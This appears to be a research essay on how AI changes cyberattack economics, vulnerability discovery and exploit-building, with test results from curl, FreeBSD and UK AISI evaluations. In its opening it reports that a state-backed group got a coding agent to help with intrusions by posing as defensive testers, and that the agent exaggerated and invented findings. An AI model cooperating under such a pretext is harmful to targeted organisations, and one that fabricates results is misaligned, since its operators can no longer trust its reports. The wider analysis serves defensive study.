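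The argument for alarm is stronger when it rests on how much of operators' time AI saves. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent against about thirty organisations. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts how the group got the agent to cooperate by presenting the work as defensive testing, then used it for an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. The model also exaggerated its findings and invented some, so people had to check them. The agent saved the group's operators a lot of time, but checking its work added a slow step.

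Unit 42's *Fracturing Software Security With Frontier AI Models* describes a hypothetical attack in which people do even less. Unit 42 is the threat-research team of Palo Alto Networks, a Glasswing partner that sells security products. In its scenario, a person reviews the research on the target and sends the phishing emails, and AI agents do nearly everything else, including writing exploits for whatever they find inside the network. Unit 42 didn't expect AI to invent new attack techniques, and it acknowledged that AI-enabled incidents were still a very small percentage of the activity it tracked.

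The formula applies to one group at a time, and the slowest stage differs between groups. Suppose a second imaginary group has enough people and money-laundering capacity for 20 attacks a month but enough flaws for only two. Tripling its flaws raises its attacks to six a month and the two groups' combined total from seven to 11, although the first group still carries out five. An investigator who mostly sees groups like the first could honestly report that nothing has changed.

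Attackers who use stolen passwords skip the first two stages, so more flaws don't help them unless a flaw gives them an easier way in.

### Attacks that don't pay

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2013) examines why so few internet users are harmed when so many have weak security. Most of the world's two billion internet users ignored most security advice, and about a fifth used a pet's name or a significant date as a password, yet criminals hijacked the accounts of fewer than 5% of users a year. When the researcher Dan Kaminsky disclosed a serious flaw in DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, close to half of the DNS infrastructure was unpatched, but "for all intents and purposes, nothing happened."

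Their explanation was that someone who attacks a crowd has to make a profit on average. In a simplified form of their equation:

profit = (1 − s) × N × p × G − C

The attacker targets N people, each of whom has a probability p of falling for the attack and would lose G. The bank or another company stops the fraud with probability s, and the whole campaign costs C. An attacker could open some accounts by guessing that the password is the name of the victim's dog, but too few people use such passwords to cover the cost of finding out the names of a million people's dogs, so those who do are safe.

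Attackers also have trouble telling who is worth attacking. Suppose one person in 100,000 is a profitable target and the attacker needs one success in ten attempts to break even. Herley showed that the attacker must then find signs that are 10,000 times more common among profitable targets than among everyone else. Even after decades of development, a mammogram is only about 14.5 times more likely to be positive in a woman who has breast cancer than in one who doesn't.

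Florêncio and Herley wrote about criminals who attack consumers for money. They excluded attackers who know their victims or target one in particular, and the long intrusions associated with spy agencies. Their argument is therefore much more reassuring about ordinary people's accounts than about a ministry or a chip manufacturer, since a government that wants one company's designs doesn't need attacks on the average company to be profitable.

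### When attempts become cheap

If this economic argument is right, lower costs will produce more attacks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attack takes $5 of labour per person, one person in 1,000 falls for it, and each victim yields $2,000 after the bank has stopped what it can. The attacker takes in $2 per person on average and loses $3. If a model cuts the cost to 50 cents, the same attack earns $1.50 per person. People who were safe because attacking them lost money are now worth attacking, even though their defences are no worse and the model hasn't found a new flaw.

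Lower costs also make it easier to choose targets. If costs fall a thousandfold, an attacker who used to need one success in ten attempts can break even with one in 10,000. The signs used to pick targets then have to be only ten times more common among profitable targets than among others, so a test as good as a mammogram would be enough. Models can also help collect these signs. In Unit 42's scenario, they read press releases, LinkedIn profiles and job adverts to learn who runs a company and what software it uses.

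Herley had earlier divided attacks into two types in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*. A scalable attack, such as spam, costs almost the same no matter how many people it reaches. A targeted attack takes effort for each victim, so it is profitable only against people who are visibly worth much more than average. AI blurs this distinction, because a model can write a personal email to each recipient or adapt an attack to each network without taking up a person's time.

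Automated attacks still cost something for each target. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a test by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), published in March 2026, in which one full attempt on a simulated company network cost about £65 in model use. No public model completed the attack. At £65 an attempt, attacking every household in a city would almost certainly lose money. Against companies that would each pay a ransom of £100,000 (an invented figure), an attacker would break even with one success in about 1,500 attempts. If this is right, cheap automation should first affect small and medium-sized organisations, which have some money but were never worth days of a skilled operator's time.

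A few things would slow this down. The NCSC found that the models' attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. Criminals would also get in each other's way. *Small World*, a paper on attackers who compete for the same victims, shows that several attackers together always extract less than one would alone. Herley suggested that defenders could waste attackers' effort by creating fake targets, such as fake online bank accounts, but this would work less well against a model because its wasted effort costs little.

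Market prices offer a rough check on whether AI has made exploits plentiful. In *Failure got cheap*, a personal blog post, lucavauda recalled a 2025 paper which argued that the cost of finding bugs would collapse. The blogger had expected the market to shift toward less prominent software. But Crowdfense, a company that buys exploits, was still offering up to $7 million for a set that takes over an iPhone and $3 million for one against the Chrome browser. These are advertised offers for some of the best-defended products, so an exploit for an obscure accounting program could have become almost free without affecting them.

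### Finding the same flaws

The value of the head start that Project Glasswing gave defenders depends on whether they find the same flaws that attackers would. Suppose attackers would find 100 usable flaws over the next year. If defenders find and fix 60 of those first, attackers are left with 40. If defenders fix only five of them, attackers are left with 95, even if defenders also fix thousands of others. Similarly, *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of the Chromium and Firefox browsers, argues that the value of a single report depends partly on how likely attackers were to exploit the flaw before another well-meaning person reported it.

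Researchers have argued about this overlap for two decades. In 2004 Eric Rescorla concluded that it was negligible, because he thought software contained so many flaws that a friendly researcher would rarely find one that an attacker would also find. He thought publishing a flaw mostly helped attackers. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) tested this on Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004. Microsoft credited a finder for 182 flaws, and at least two people had independently reported 14 of them (7.69%). The true share was probably higher, because Ozment could count only reports that arrived while Microsoft was preparing a fix, which usually took less than three months.

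Later estimates range widely. Ablon and Bogart found that after 90 days outsiders had discovered and disclosed a median of 0.87% of the flaws the private group held, and after a year 5.76%. Over all 14 years of data, the figure was 40%. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and a colleague estimated 15 to 20% a year in a study that CyberScoop reported in 2017. Harvard's Belfer Center later published a version as *Taking Stock* (2017).

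These figures measure different things. Ozment counted flaws that people had reported to the software's maker, whereas Ablon and Bogart compared a secret collection with what the public later found. Their figure is the most relevant to the question about Glasswing, but a yearly rate depends on when the second finder discovered each flaw. The security company Flashpoint objected that RAND probably didn't know that date for most of them.

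All of these estimates also come from a time when people did most of the searching. An overlap of 6% in a year reflects how hard outsiders searched that year, and defenders can search much harder with an AI model. If every flaw were equally easy to find, fixing 1,000 flaws out of 2,000 would remove half of every attacker's stock, while fixing 1,000 out of 100,000 would remove 1%. The effect therefore depends on the total number of flaws, which Stamos was unsure about when he asked whether the supply was finite.

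There is some evidence that the supply of undiscovered flaws can run down. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) found strong statistical evidence that the rate at which people reported flaws in OpenBSD fell over seven and a half years. Of the reported flaws, 62% had been there since the study's starting point. But the 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in 2026 was also in the system during those years, so better tools may find many flaws even where people with older tools are finding fewer.

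In practice, some flaws are easier to find than others, which probably increases the overlap. Ozment expected people who used similar tools to find the same flaws, and two people who give the same code to the same model are using very similar tools. Ablon and Bogart thought the overlap they measured was low partly because secretive attackers and researchers who publish look for different flaws and use different methods. If both groups start using models, this difference may shrink.

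Schneier's remark that nobody needed Mythos to find these flaws therefore strengthens the case for fixing them early, which is awkward for sceptics. If older and cheaper models can find the same flaws, so can criminals. Someone who thinks only Mythos could have found them has less reason to hurry, at least until attackers have something equally good.

Even a large overlap might not reduce attacks. Ablon and Bogart suggested that an attacker might need only a few flaws because each one tends to stay secret for a long time. The exploits in their data lasted 6.9 years on average. If a group has only enough operators to run five attacks a month, taking away 60 of its 100 flaws may not stop any attacks. Early access would reduce attacks soonest where flaws are already scarce, as exploit prices suggest they are for iPhones.

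### After the fix comes out

The other half of Rescorla's argument was that publishing a fix shows attackers where to look. If they would never have found the flaw otherwise, publishing the fix endangers owners who don't install it, and many don't. He had reported that fewer than 40% of system administrators had installed a long-available patch against Slapper, an internet worm.

In a simple comparison, publishing a fix does more good than harm if the chance that attackers would have found the flaw on their own is higher than the share of machines still unpatched when a working exploit appears. Every machine is at risk if attackers find an unfixed flaw, so a 6% chance of discovery puts 6% of machines at risk on average. If 40% of machines would still be unpatched when an exploit appears, publishing does harm at a 6% chance of discovery and good at 50%. The comparison leaves out time, which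 favours publishing, because the chance that somebody finds a secret flaw grows every year while the number of unpatched machines shrinks.

AI raises both numbers. Attackers with good models are more likely to find a flaw themselves, which is a reason to fix it. They can also turn a published fix into an exploit sooner, while more machines are still unpatched. An "N-day" is a flaw that is already public, often with a fix available. Unit 42 warned that defenders would soon be dealing with "N-hours instead of N-days".

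Careful owners lose proportionally the most from this. Suppose attackers need 22 days to build an exploit after a fix comes out. (That was the median in Ablon and Bogart's data, although those exploits were for secret flaws, and a published fix would give attackers a head start.) An owner who installs the fix on day 20 is never in danger, and one who installs it on day 90 is in danger for 68 days. If a model builds the exploit in one day, they are in danger for 19 and 89 days. The slow owner's period of danger grows by about a third, while the careful owner's goes from nothing to almost three weeks. People at organisations that patch slowly may therefore notice less change than people at organisations that patch quickly.

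Open-source software is probably the most exposed. In Unit 42's tests, frontier models were very good at finding flaws in source code, but only marginally better than public models when they had just the compiled program. Fixes for open-source software are also published as source code, and each company that has built the software into its own product must then include the fix in an update before its customers can install it.

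### Compared with what?

Added risk depends on two comparisons. One is with the tools and models that attackers already have. Anthropic relied on it in June when it defended Fable 5. The other is with what attackers will soon have anyway, and it can be as important as the model's skill. In its simplest form:

added harm = extra attacks a week × weeks until an equivalent is available

If a new model makes 10 more successful attacks possible each week, and attackers could get an equally good one elsewhere after four weeks, the release adds 40 attacks. If nothing comparable appears for a year, it adds 520. The same calculation gives the number of attacks a company prevents by holding a model back. With a four-week lead, it would prevent 40, and defenders' head start would end before most industrial operators in TXOne's survey had done their next round of patching. A one-year lead would give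 even slow organisations time for several rounds.

Anthropic's lead is probably different at each stage. Kimi K3 came out less than four months after the announcement of Mythos Preview. Woodward and Rogoyski, who reviewed the British and American government tests of K3, call the gap between open and closed models on cyber tasks "real but narrowing". The gap was widest in writing complete exploits. An estimate of how long Anthropic's lead lasted therefore has to specify the stage.

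Comparing each model only with the one before it can also mislead. Suppose every release makes attackers 8% more productive. Each change is small, but after ten releases attackers are more than twice as productive. Mythos can therefore be incremental, as Schneier and Raghavan said, and still matter. A company deciding whether to release one model should compare it with what is already available, but the size of any single step hardly matters to a hospital deciding whether to replace equipment it will use until 2040.

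### Forecasts that could fail

Some warnings about AI can't be proved wrong. In *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, Herley (2016) pointed out that if a forecast has no time limit, events can confirm it but never refute it. If someone says that thieves will guess a six-character password, no number of years without a theft disproves the claim, since it may happen tomorrow. Herley had used a six-letter, lower-case password at a major online retailer for 15 years without incident.

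Saying that thieves *could* guess the password is weaker still. Anything that isn't impossible could happen, so the statement is true whatever the thieves do. The phrase "a sufficiently motivated attacker" has the same problem, because if no attack comes, people can always say that nobody was motivated enough. Herley's main concern was that security advice can therefore only accumulate, since a new attack is a reason to add a precaution but no period without attacks is long enough to justify dropping one.

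An untestable warning may still be true. In Herley's example, passengers on a ship without lifeboats have the same voyage as passengers on a ship with them, unless the ship sinks. But because the claim that Mythos Preview was dangerous is untestable, several quiet months after April 2026 can't refute it. They can refute only forecasts that something observable would happen by a certain time, and the forecasts from 2026 vary a good deal in how closely they fit that description.

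| Forecast or claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Stamos, April: open-weight models will match the leading closed models at finding bugs in about six months | Tests after October 2026 in which open-weight models still find clearly fewer |
| Lindner, April: Mythos changes nothing | A lasting rise in break-ins that use newly found or newly fixed flaws |
| Anthropic, April: early access gives defenders a head start | Attackers' new zero-days rarely being flaws that Glasswing's members had already found |
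| Unit 42, April: attackers will exploit published flaws within hours | Attacks still typically starting days or weeks after a fix, once such models are widely available |
| Five Eyes agencies, June: "The timeline is not years, it is months" | Nothing, because the agencies did not say what would happen |
| OpenAI and others, August: attacks will be "far more widespread and sophisticated" within months | A flat count of attacks by mid-2027, if the signatories had said which count |
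| Amodei, by September: AI agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months | Nothing, despite the deadline, because of the word "could" |

Sceptics can also explain away evidence against their view. If break-ins rise, Lindner could say that the attackers would have got in anyway, and nobody can rerun 2026 without Mythos to check. His claim would be easier to test if he named a kind of attack that he expects to stay level, such as break-ins through flaws less than a month old.

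Changes in the rate of rare attacks are harder to detect. Herley noted that if an attack hits one user in a million each year, researchers would have to watch millions of users for several years to learn whether a precaution works. Researchers can use a few months of records to tell whether a launch affected common crimes such as ransomware, but not whether it doubled the chance of a blackout that happens once in 20 years.

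Herley's remedy was to state the conditions under which a difference should appear. For a model launch, such a forecast might be that break-ins through newly fixed flaws will be at least 50% more common in 2027 than in 2025 among companies that take more than 30 days to install fixes. Neither side made a forecast that specific in the spring of 2026.

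## Tests of finding flaws with older and cheaper models

In April 2026, Schneier said that nobody needed Mythos to find the flaws Anthropic had published. This was one of the few claims from that month that people could test immediately. He based it on work by Aisle, which sells its own AI system for finding and fixing flaws. Anthropic would have agreed in part, since it had said that the older Claude Opus 4.6 was good at finding flaws. It was still unclear how much of the work a far smaller and cheaper model could do.

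### Eight models and one function

Stanislav Fort, Aisle's founder and chief scientist, described the test in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. The company took the flawed FreeBSD function out of the surrounding code and showed it to eight small or cheap models. It also told them that the function handles credentials sent over the network and that the sender controls their stated length. Each model got one question and no tools.

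The function copies up to 400 bytes into a 96-byte space, so anyone looking at it who knows that an attacker chooses the length need only compare the two numbers to find the flaw. All eight models identified the overflow and rated its severity high or critical. The smallest, GPT-OSS-20b, has 3.6 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model) active at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens, compared with at least $25 for Mythos Preview.

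The OpenBSD flaw is harder to work out. When two computers exchange data over the internet, the sender numbers every byte, and the receiver can report which ranges have arrived so that the sender resends only the missing bytes. OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. The code deletes a gap when a report covers it, and adds a new gap to the end of the list when a report starts beyond everything received so far. No correct report can start both before an existing gap and after everything received, so the programmers didn't plan for one that does.

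But the byte numbers start again from zero after about four billion, much as the hours on a clock repeat. The code decides which of two numbers comes first by going the shorter way round. Suppose the only gap starts at 1 o'clock and the latest data received ends at 2. An attacker reports data starting at 7:30. The code treats 7:30 as later than 2, because it is five and a half hours ahead, and as earlier than 1, because it is five and a half hours behind. It deletes the only gap, then tries to attach a new one to the now empty list, and the machine crashes. Checking that the reported start lay within the recently sent data would have prevented this.

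Only one of the eight models, GPT-OSS-120b, identified the whole chain. Kimi K2 identified part of it, and the other six failed. Gemma 4 31B followed the code to the point where it would crash but missed both mistakes that let an attacker reach that point. DeepSeek R1 considered the circular numbering but ruled it out. Qwen3 32B, which had rated the FreeBSD flaw correctly, called the OpenBSD code "robust". Aisle graded the answers itself, but it published the full transcripts.

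Fort called this uneven ability "jagged" and concluded that a company's advantage lies in the system built around the model, the software and expertise that decide what the model looks at and check what it reports. He sells such a system, so he has a commercial interest in this conclusion. He acknowledged the test's main limit, that the models didn't have to search. Mythos Preview had picked this function out of hundreds of files, whereas Aisle knew which function to show its models because Anthropic had published the finding.

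### The same function after the fix

A program that called all code vulnerable would also have scored eight out of eight. Chase Brower made this point on X by giving GPT-OSS-20b the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, which the model still called vulnerable. Fort called this a very fair test and published a larger version on 9 April, in which six models examined both the flawed and the repaired function three times each. They caught the flaw in all 18 runs on the old code, but wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. Some models reported that a sender could get past the new check with a negative length, but FreeBSD stores the length as a kind of number that can't be negative.

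Suppose a program has 1,000 functions and one of them is flawed. With that error rate, a model that checks every function produces:

false reports = 999 × 12/18 = 666

The reviewer gets 667 reports, one of which is real. At an hour each, they would take a full-time reviewer about four months.

Models would probably wrongly flag less than two-thirds of safe functions in ordinary code, because a repaired function still looks a lot like the flawed one and Aisle's prompt pushed the models to look for vulnerabilities. But nearly all code is safe, so even a model that wrongly flagged only 1% of safe functions would give the reviewer ten false reports for each real one.

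GPT-OSS-120b was right in all three runs on the repaired function. That is weak evidence, since a model that raised a false alarm half the time would pass all three runs one time in eight. GPT-OSS-120b failed another of Aisle's tests, a short Java program that looks dangerous but is safe. The program puts a fixed word, the user's input and another fixed word into a list, removes the first item, then sends the second remaining item to a database. That item is a fixed word, so the user's input never reaches the database.

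GPT-OSS-20b, which had raised a false alarm on the repaired FreeBSD function every time, judged the Java program correctly. Many larger models got it wrong, including every Anthropic model up to Opus 4.5, though Opus 4.6 passed. Nobody outside Anthropic's programme could run the same tests on Mythos Preview, so the tests don't show whether it would have raised fewer false alarms.

### Searching without a hint

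About a week after the Mythos announcement, Aisle tried the harder task of searching a large body of code. It built nano-analyzer, a scanner of about 1,700 lines. *System Over Model*, by Stanislav Fort, presents it as the simplest design that could work. For every file, a cheap model writes a briefing on what the file does and where outside data comes in. The scanner then sends a second request to look for flaws using the briefing. It reviews each finding several times, searching the rest of the code for relevant words, and a cheap model acting as arbiter makes the final decision. The scanner never runs the code it examines.

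Aisle first tried it on the whole 1,653-line FreeBSD file that contains the known flaw, both before and after the repair. Three of the models were also in the earlier test, so their results show what the extra steps changed.

| Model | Flaw caught, function alone | False alarm after the fix, function alone | Flaw caught, nano-analyzer | False alarm after the fix, nano-analyzer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
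| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| **Total** | **9 of 9** | **4 of 9** | **6 of 9** | **1 of 9** |

The models raised fewer false alarms and missed the real flaw more often. They also had a harder task, because they were given a whole file instead of one function. Aisle counted a false alarm only when a model reported the old flaw in the repaired file, so the figures leave out any other flaws the model wrongly reported there.

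The scanner did worse on flaws that were harder to spot. In 2025, Aisle's full commercial system had found 15 flaws in OpenSSL, the widely used encryption software. Nano-analyzer reliably caught only a handful of them, and there were some that no model found. Fort thought the scanner would miss most of Aisle's more complex finds. That supports his argument that the system matters, but it also means a cheap model in a simple system is no substitute for a better one.

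Then Aisle ran the scanner on the entire FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines, using GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model at the time. After ten hours it had hundreds of findings left. Aisle sorted them by confidence and examined the top 30 to 40 with coding assistants. Fort listed two bugs as confirmed, both in the same part of the kernel as the famous flaw, and the maintainer Rick Macklem was committing a fix for one. A third, in networking code, was about 26 years old, and FreeBSD's security team was still working out whether an attacker could use it. This scan, another of OpenBSD and all the tests of the six models cost less than $100 in total.

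These bugs were new, so nobody could have told the model where to look. But Aisle read only the top of the list and didn't publish how many of those 30 to 40 were wrong.

*System Over Model, Tested*, by the independent researcher clearbluejar, counts the findings nano-analyzer reported on the part of the kernel that contains the FreeBSD flaw. The scan covered about 50 files and 20,000 lines of code from before the repair, using two open models that run on a single consumer graphics card. With Gemma 4 31B, the scanner reported 30 findings but missed the flaw, because the model's analysis included a length check that wasn't in the code. With GPT-OSS-20b, it reported 21 findings. That model detected the flaw but classified it as valid in only one of three rounds of checking, so the scanner dropped it.

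Both misses were partly due to chance. Gemma caught the flaw in all 17 further runs on the same file, and GPT-OSS-20b's finding survived the checking stage in 11 of 14 repeats. A single failure or success could easily lead a tester to the wrong conclusion about a model.

The false alarms were a bigger problem. The researcher checked all 30 of Gemma's findings against the code, and only one was a real defect, an unrelated programming error that could make the system lock up. If the rest of the kernel produced findings at the same rate, a full scan would produce 21,000. Aisle's scan produced hundreds, so the number of false alarms depends heavily on the model and the kind of code.

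The researcher then added a step that made the same model check whether an attacker could reach each suspected flaw. That cut the 30 findings to five and the other model's 21 to four. When the researcher tested the step on the real FreeBSD flaw, it kept the flaw all five times. This is good evidence that a better system can make up for some of a model's weakness. However, the researcher designed the step after reading the false alarms it was meant to remove, and hadn't tried it on unfamiliar code. The whole experiment cost about $12. The researcher teaches a course on this kind of work, and so has a stake in the result, but a much smaller one than Aisle's.

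### A year of reports to curl

The longest public test used curl, a free program and library for transferring data over the internet. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), on his blog daniel.haxx.se, that curl has perhaps thirty billion installations. Stenberg reports what each tool finds, and curl's maintainers, not the tools' makers, decide which findings are vulnerabilities.

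AI tools had checked the code well before Mythos. In October 2025, according to his weekly email *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*, the team finished reviewing 809 possible issues from Aisle and another company, ZeroPath. About 15% were real problems. By May 2026, the two companies' tools and OpenAI's Codex Security had led to between 200 and 300 fixes.

Stenberg was supposed to get access to Mythos Preview through the Linux Foundation. After weeks of delay, he accepted an offer to have someone who already had access run a scan for him. The report arrived on 6 May and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team spent some hours on them and agreed that one was a vulnerability, which it rated low in severity. Three were false positives that described behaviour curl's documentation already warns about, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty other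 bugs, with barely any errors.

On 11 May Stenberg wrote on daniel.haxx.se that the hype around Mythos "was primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than earlier tools. He acknowledged that it might do better on other software, and said that any project that had not yet used AI scanners would probably find a huge number of flaws with them.

The comparison put Mythos at a disadvantage because, as Stenberg pointed out, earlier tools had already found the easy flaws. The test was also a single scan, done by reading the source code. In Anthropic's own searches, the model could run a program and see whether it crashed, which helps it rule out false alarms.

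The number of confirmed flaws then rose sharply. In April, curl fixed eight vulnerabilities in one release, bringing the project's total to 188 (daniel.haxx.se, 2026). In June it fixed a record 18, including the one from Mythos and one that had been in the code since March 2001. Four were of medium severity and 14 were low, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. Aisle had found six of the 18, Stenberg wrote in *[Daniel's week] June 26, 2026*.

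That month, a security engineer from the consultancy Trail of Bits spent a week testing OpenAI's models on curl, in cooperation with OpenAI, and reported 22 issues. Curl's team treated one as a vulnerability, according to *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*.

By late May curl was getting more than one security report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. The maintainers were so worn out that they refused all vulnerability reports in July. When they reopened in August they expected a flood of reports, but only seven came in the first week, one of them a vulnerability, as Stenberg wrote in the email archive that begins with *[Daniel's week] August 1, 2026*.

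On 24 August Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that Codex Security's list was empty. Aisle then ran its own system, and a day later Stenberg posted the score as "Mythos: 0 Aisle: 29". Within days, the curl project accepted six of the 29 reports as vulnerabilities, all low-severity. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, called the result "six to zero".

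The six flaws were real, and they show that code can still contain flaws when Mythos finds none. But the comparison favors Aisle. Curl had already fixed what Mythos and Codex Security reported earlier, which left them less to find than a tool checking the code for the first time. Aisle also decided to look after hearing that the others had found nothing. The result doesn't show what cheap models can do, because Aisle's commercial system uses a range of models, which have included Anthropic's.

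### The autumn, and Stenberg's verdict

On 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported the worst curl flaw of the year, which she had found with OSS Scanner, the company's service for checking open-source projects. When someone uses curl to upload a file, a hostile server can interrupt the transfer so that curl uses memory it has already freed. The server can then fill that memory with its own data and may be able to make curl run the attacker's code. This takes a good deal of luck. For example, the victim must be uploading about 135 kilobytes to the attacker's server, and the attacker must know how the victim's copy of curl arranges its memory. Stenberg thought an attempt would most likely just crash the program.

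Curl rated the flaw HIGH, its second-highest grade, which it had last given in October 2023. The team moved its next release two weeks earlier, to 14 October. Stenberg (2026) announced 22 fixes in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* a week before the release, and daniel.haxx.se's *curl 8.23.0* put the final number at 24. Aisle claimed credit for 18 of them.

In late October one of curl's maintainers signed the project up for regular scans by OSS Scanner. An email on 5 November reported 45 vulnerabilities from the first scan. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg writes that his team judged five to be vulnerabilities, all low severity, 36 to be ordinary bugs and three not to be bugs. The remaining finding was completely wrong, because the change it recommended would have created the vulnerability it reported.

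| Scan | Items reported | Accepted as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, May | 5 | 1 |
| Trail of Bits with OpenAI, June | 22 | 1 |
| Aisle, August | 29 | 6 within days, with others still in the queue |
| Anthropic's OSS Scanner, November | 45 | 5 |

Of the 45 reports from the November scan, 41 identified real mistakes in the code, but only five (11%) identified vulnerabilities. Stenberg thought the reports were of high quality but "way too eager" to call things vulnerabilities. Curl had also raised its standard for a low-severity vulnerability by then, so the 11% isn't strictly comparable with earlier figures. The maintainers still had to read every report to work out which mistakes mattered, which is the slow part of the work.

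By late November curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, compared with about 170 published in all previous years. Stenberg wrote that every one of the hundreds of reports from the last few months had used AI to some extent. Aisle was the largest single finder, with 30 of the 52 vulnerabilities that curl announced in June, September and October. At least seven of the 81 came from Anthropic's tools, counting the one in May, the HIGH flaw and the five in November. Stenberg didn't think Anthropic had said which model OSS Scanner uses, so the HIGH flaw can't confidently be credited to Mythos.

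In his autumn posts, Stenberg did not take back his comments about marketing. The HIGH flaw is the best evidence against him, because Aisle, ZeroPath and OpenAI had all scanned curl before September, although the bug may be newer than some of those scans. In his favour, Aisle found several times as many vulnerabilities as Anthropic did. He also called the November findings trivial and said it would be reasonable to reconsider taking part if they stayed that way. His opinion of AI reports in general had changed much more. He had complained for years about invented ones, but now wrote that they had practically disappeared since the spring and that the problem was "high volume, high quality".

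Curl is one of the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, so Mythos's low count in May is weak evidence of what it would find in neglected software. The 81 flaws suggest that even well-kept code still has many. Stenberg expected the number of remaining flaws to fall eventually. He said newly reported flaws would then be younger, because the old ones would be gone, but in June their median age was still over six years. He also noted that the AI tools had found only familiar kinds of mistake, which is some reassurance against Stamos's fear that each new model will reveal kinds of flaw nobody had imagined.

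Aisle had tuned nano-analyzer's prompts to find mistakes in handling memory, but Stenberg counted only 14 such flaws among the 81 in curl. Cheap scanners may therefore do worse on mature software than the FreeBSD results suggest.

### From a finding to an attack

These tests are good evidence that finding flaws does not require Mythos. Small models can recognise a simple flaw when someone shows them the right code, and a cheap system can find some new flaws in a large program if a person is willing to read through the false alarms. Nobody yet knows how much better Mythos is. Measuring this would require giving Mythos and an older model the same unfamiliar code, instructions and budget, then counting both the real flaws and the false alarms. Curl came closest to such a test, but its tools ran one after another, so later tools searched code in which flaws found by earlier ones had already been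 fixed.

The false alarms waste attackers' time too, but a criminal who needs only one way in can stop at the first real flaw, while a maintainer has to deal with every report. If Evans is right that a model can use exploits to discard its own false alarms, a model that is worse at building exploits would also be worse at finding flaws.

Aisle's tests barely tested that skill. Aisle told the models which protections were missing and asked how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw, and most gave sensible plans. It then gave them a problem that Mythos had faced. The attack needed more than 1,000 bytes, but the overflow allowed only 304. Mythos had split the attack across 15 messages, which none of the smaller models suggested. Several proposed other ways round the limit, such as a much shorter attack that only gains full privileges. Fort thought these were plausible starting points, but nobody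 ran any of them.

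## Tests of building exploits and attacking simulated networks

Unlike Aisle, other testers have made models carry out attacks and prove that the attacks worked. The testers usually switch off a model's safeguards first and tell it to attack. Their results therefore show what a model can do, not what a criminal with an ordinary account could get it to do.

### How a model proves it has broken in

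Testers hide a "flag", a secret string of characters, where an ordinary user can't read it. A model that submits the right string has got past the protection. In a capture-the-flag exercise (CTF), which human hackers also do for sport, the target is a small system with a weakness, and each exercise tests one or two skills. In an exploit benchmark, testers show the model a flaw from real software and ask for a working attack. In a cyber range, which is a simulated network, the model has to complete a chain of steps, moving from machine to machine until it reaches its goal.

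A small improvement in a model's reliability can greatly increase how often it completes an attack on a simulated network, which can look like a new ability. If all the steps of a 32-step attack are equally hard, a model that gets through each step 96% of the time will finish the attack in 27% of its attempts (0.96^32 ≈ 0.27). A model that gets through each step 98% of the time will finish in 52%.

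### The AI Security Institute's results

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published its first results for Mythos Preview in April in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag challenges. No model had solved any at that level before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

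The attack begins after someone has got into the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies on its own once it had that access, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Mythos Preview failed a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the part made of ordinary office technology, so its failure is weak evidence of how it would handle industrial equipment.

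AISI then received a later checkpoint (saved version) of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that this checkpoint finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck, because a model with a 45% chance of success on each attempt would finish three or fewer of ten about a quarter of the time, and six or more about as often. The Cooling Tower result is stronger evidence of improvement, because no model had completed that test before.

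AISI also estimates the length of the tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In February it calculated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both far above that trend, but AISI couldn't say by how much. The longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed every task longer than eight hours on every attempt.

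Experts ran all these tests, so the results don't show what a beginner could do. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes an earlier experiment in which novices and technically skilled people struggled with hard CTFs, even with eight hours and a chatbot from August 2025. RAND found that people with no security expertise can now solve all of those exercises in under an hour if they can install Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. That supports Zach Lewis's worry about inexperienced attackers, although a CTF is much simpler than a company's network.

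### Working exploits for real flaws

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of exploit-building. It covers 898 real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages) and 193 in the Linux kernel. Each model received the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It then had one attempt of up to two hours to run its own code on the target and capture the flag. A second AI system judged whether the model had used the flaw it was given.

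| Model | Flags captured | Exploits using the given flaw | Those that still worked with standard protections on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
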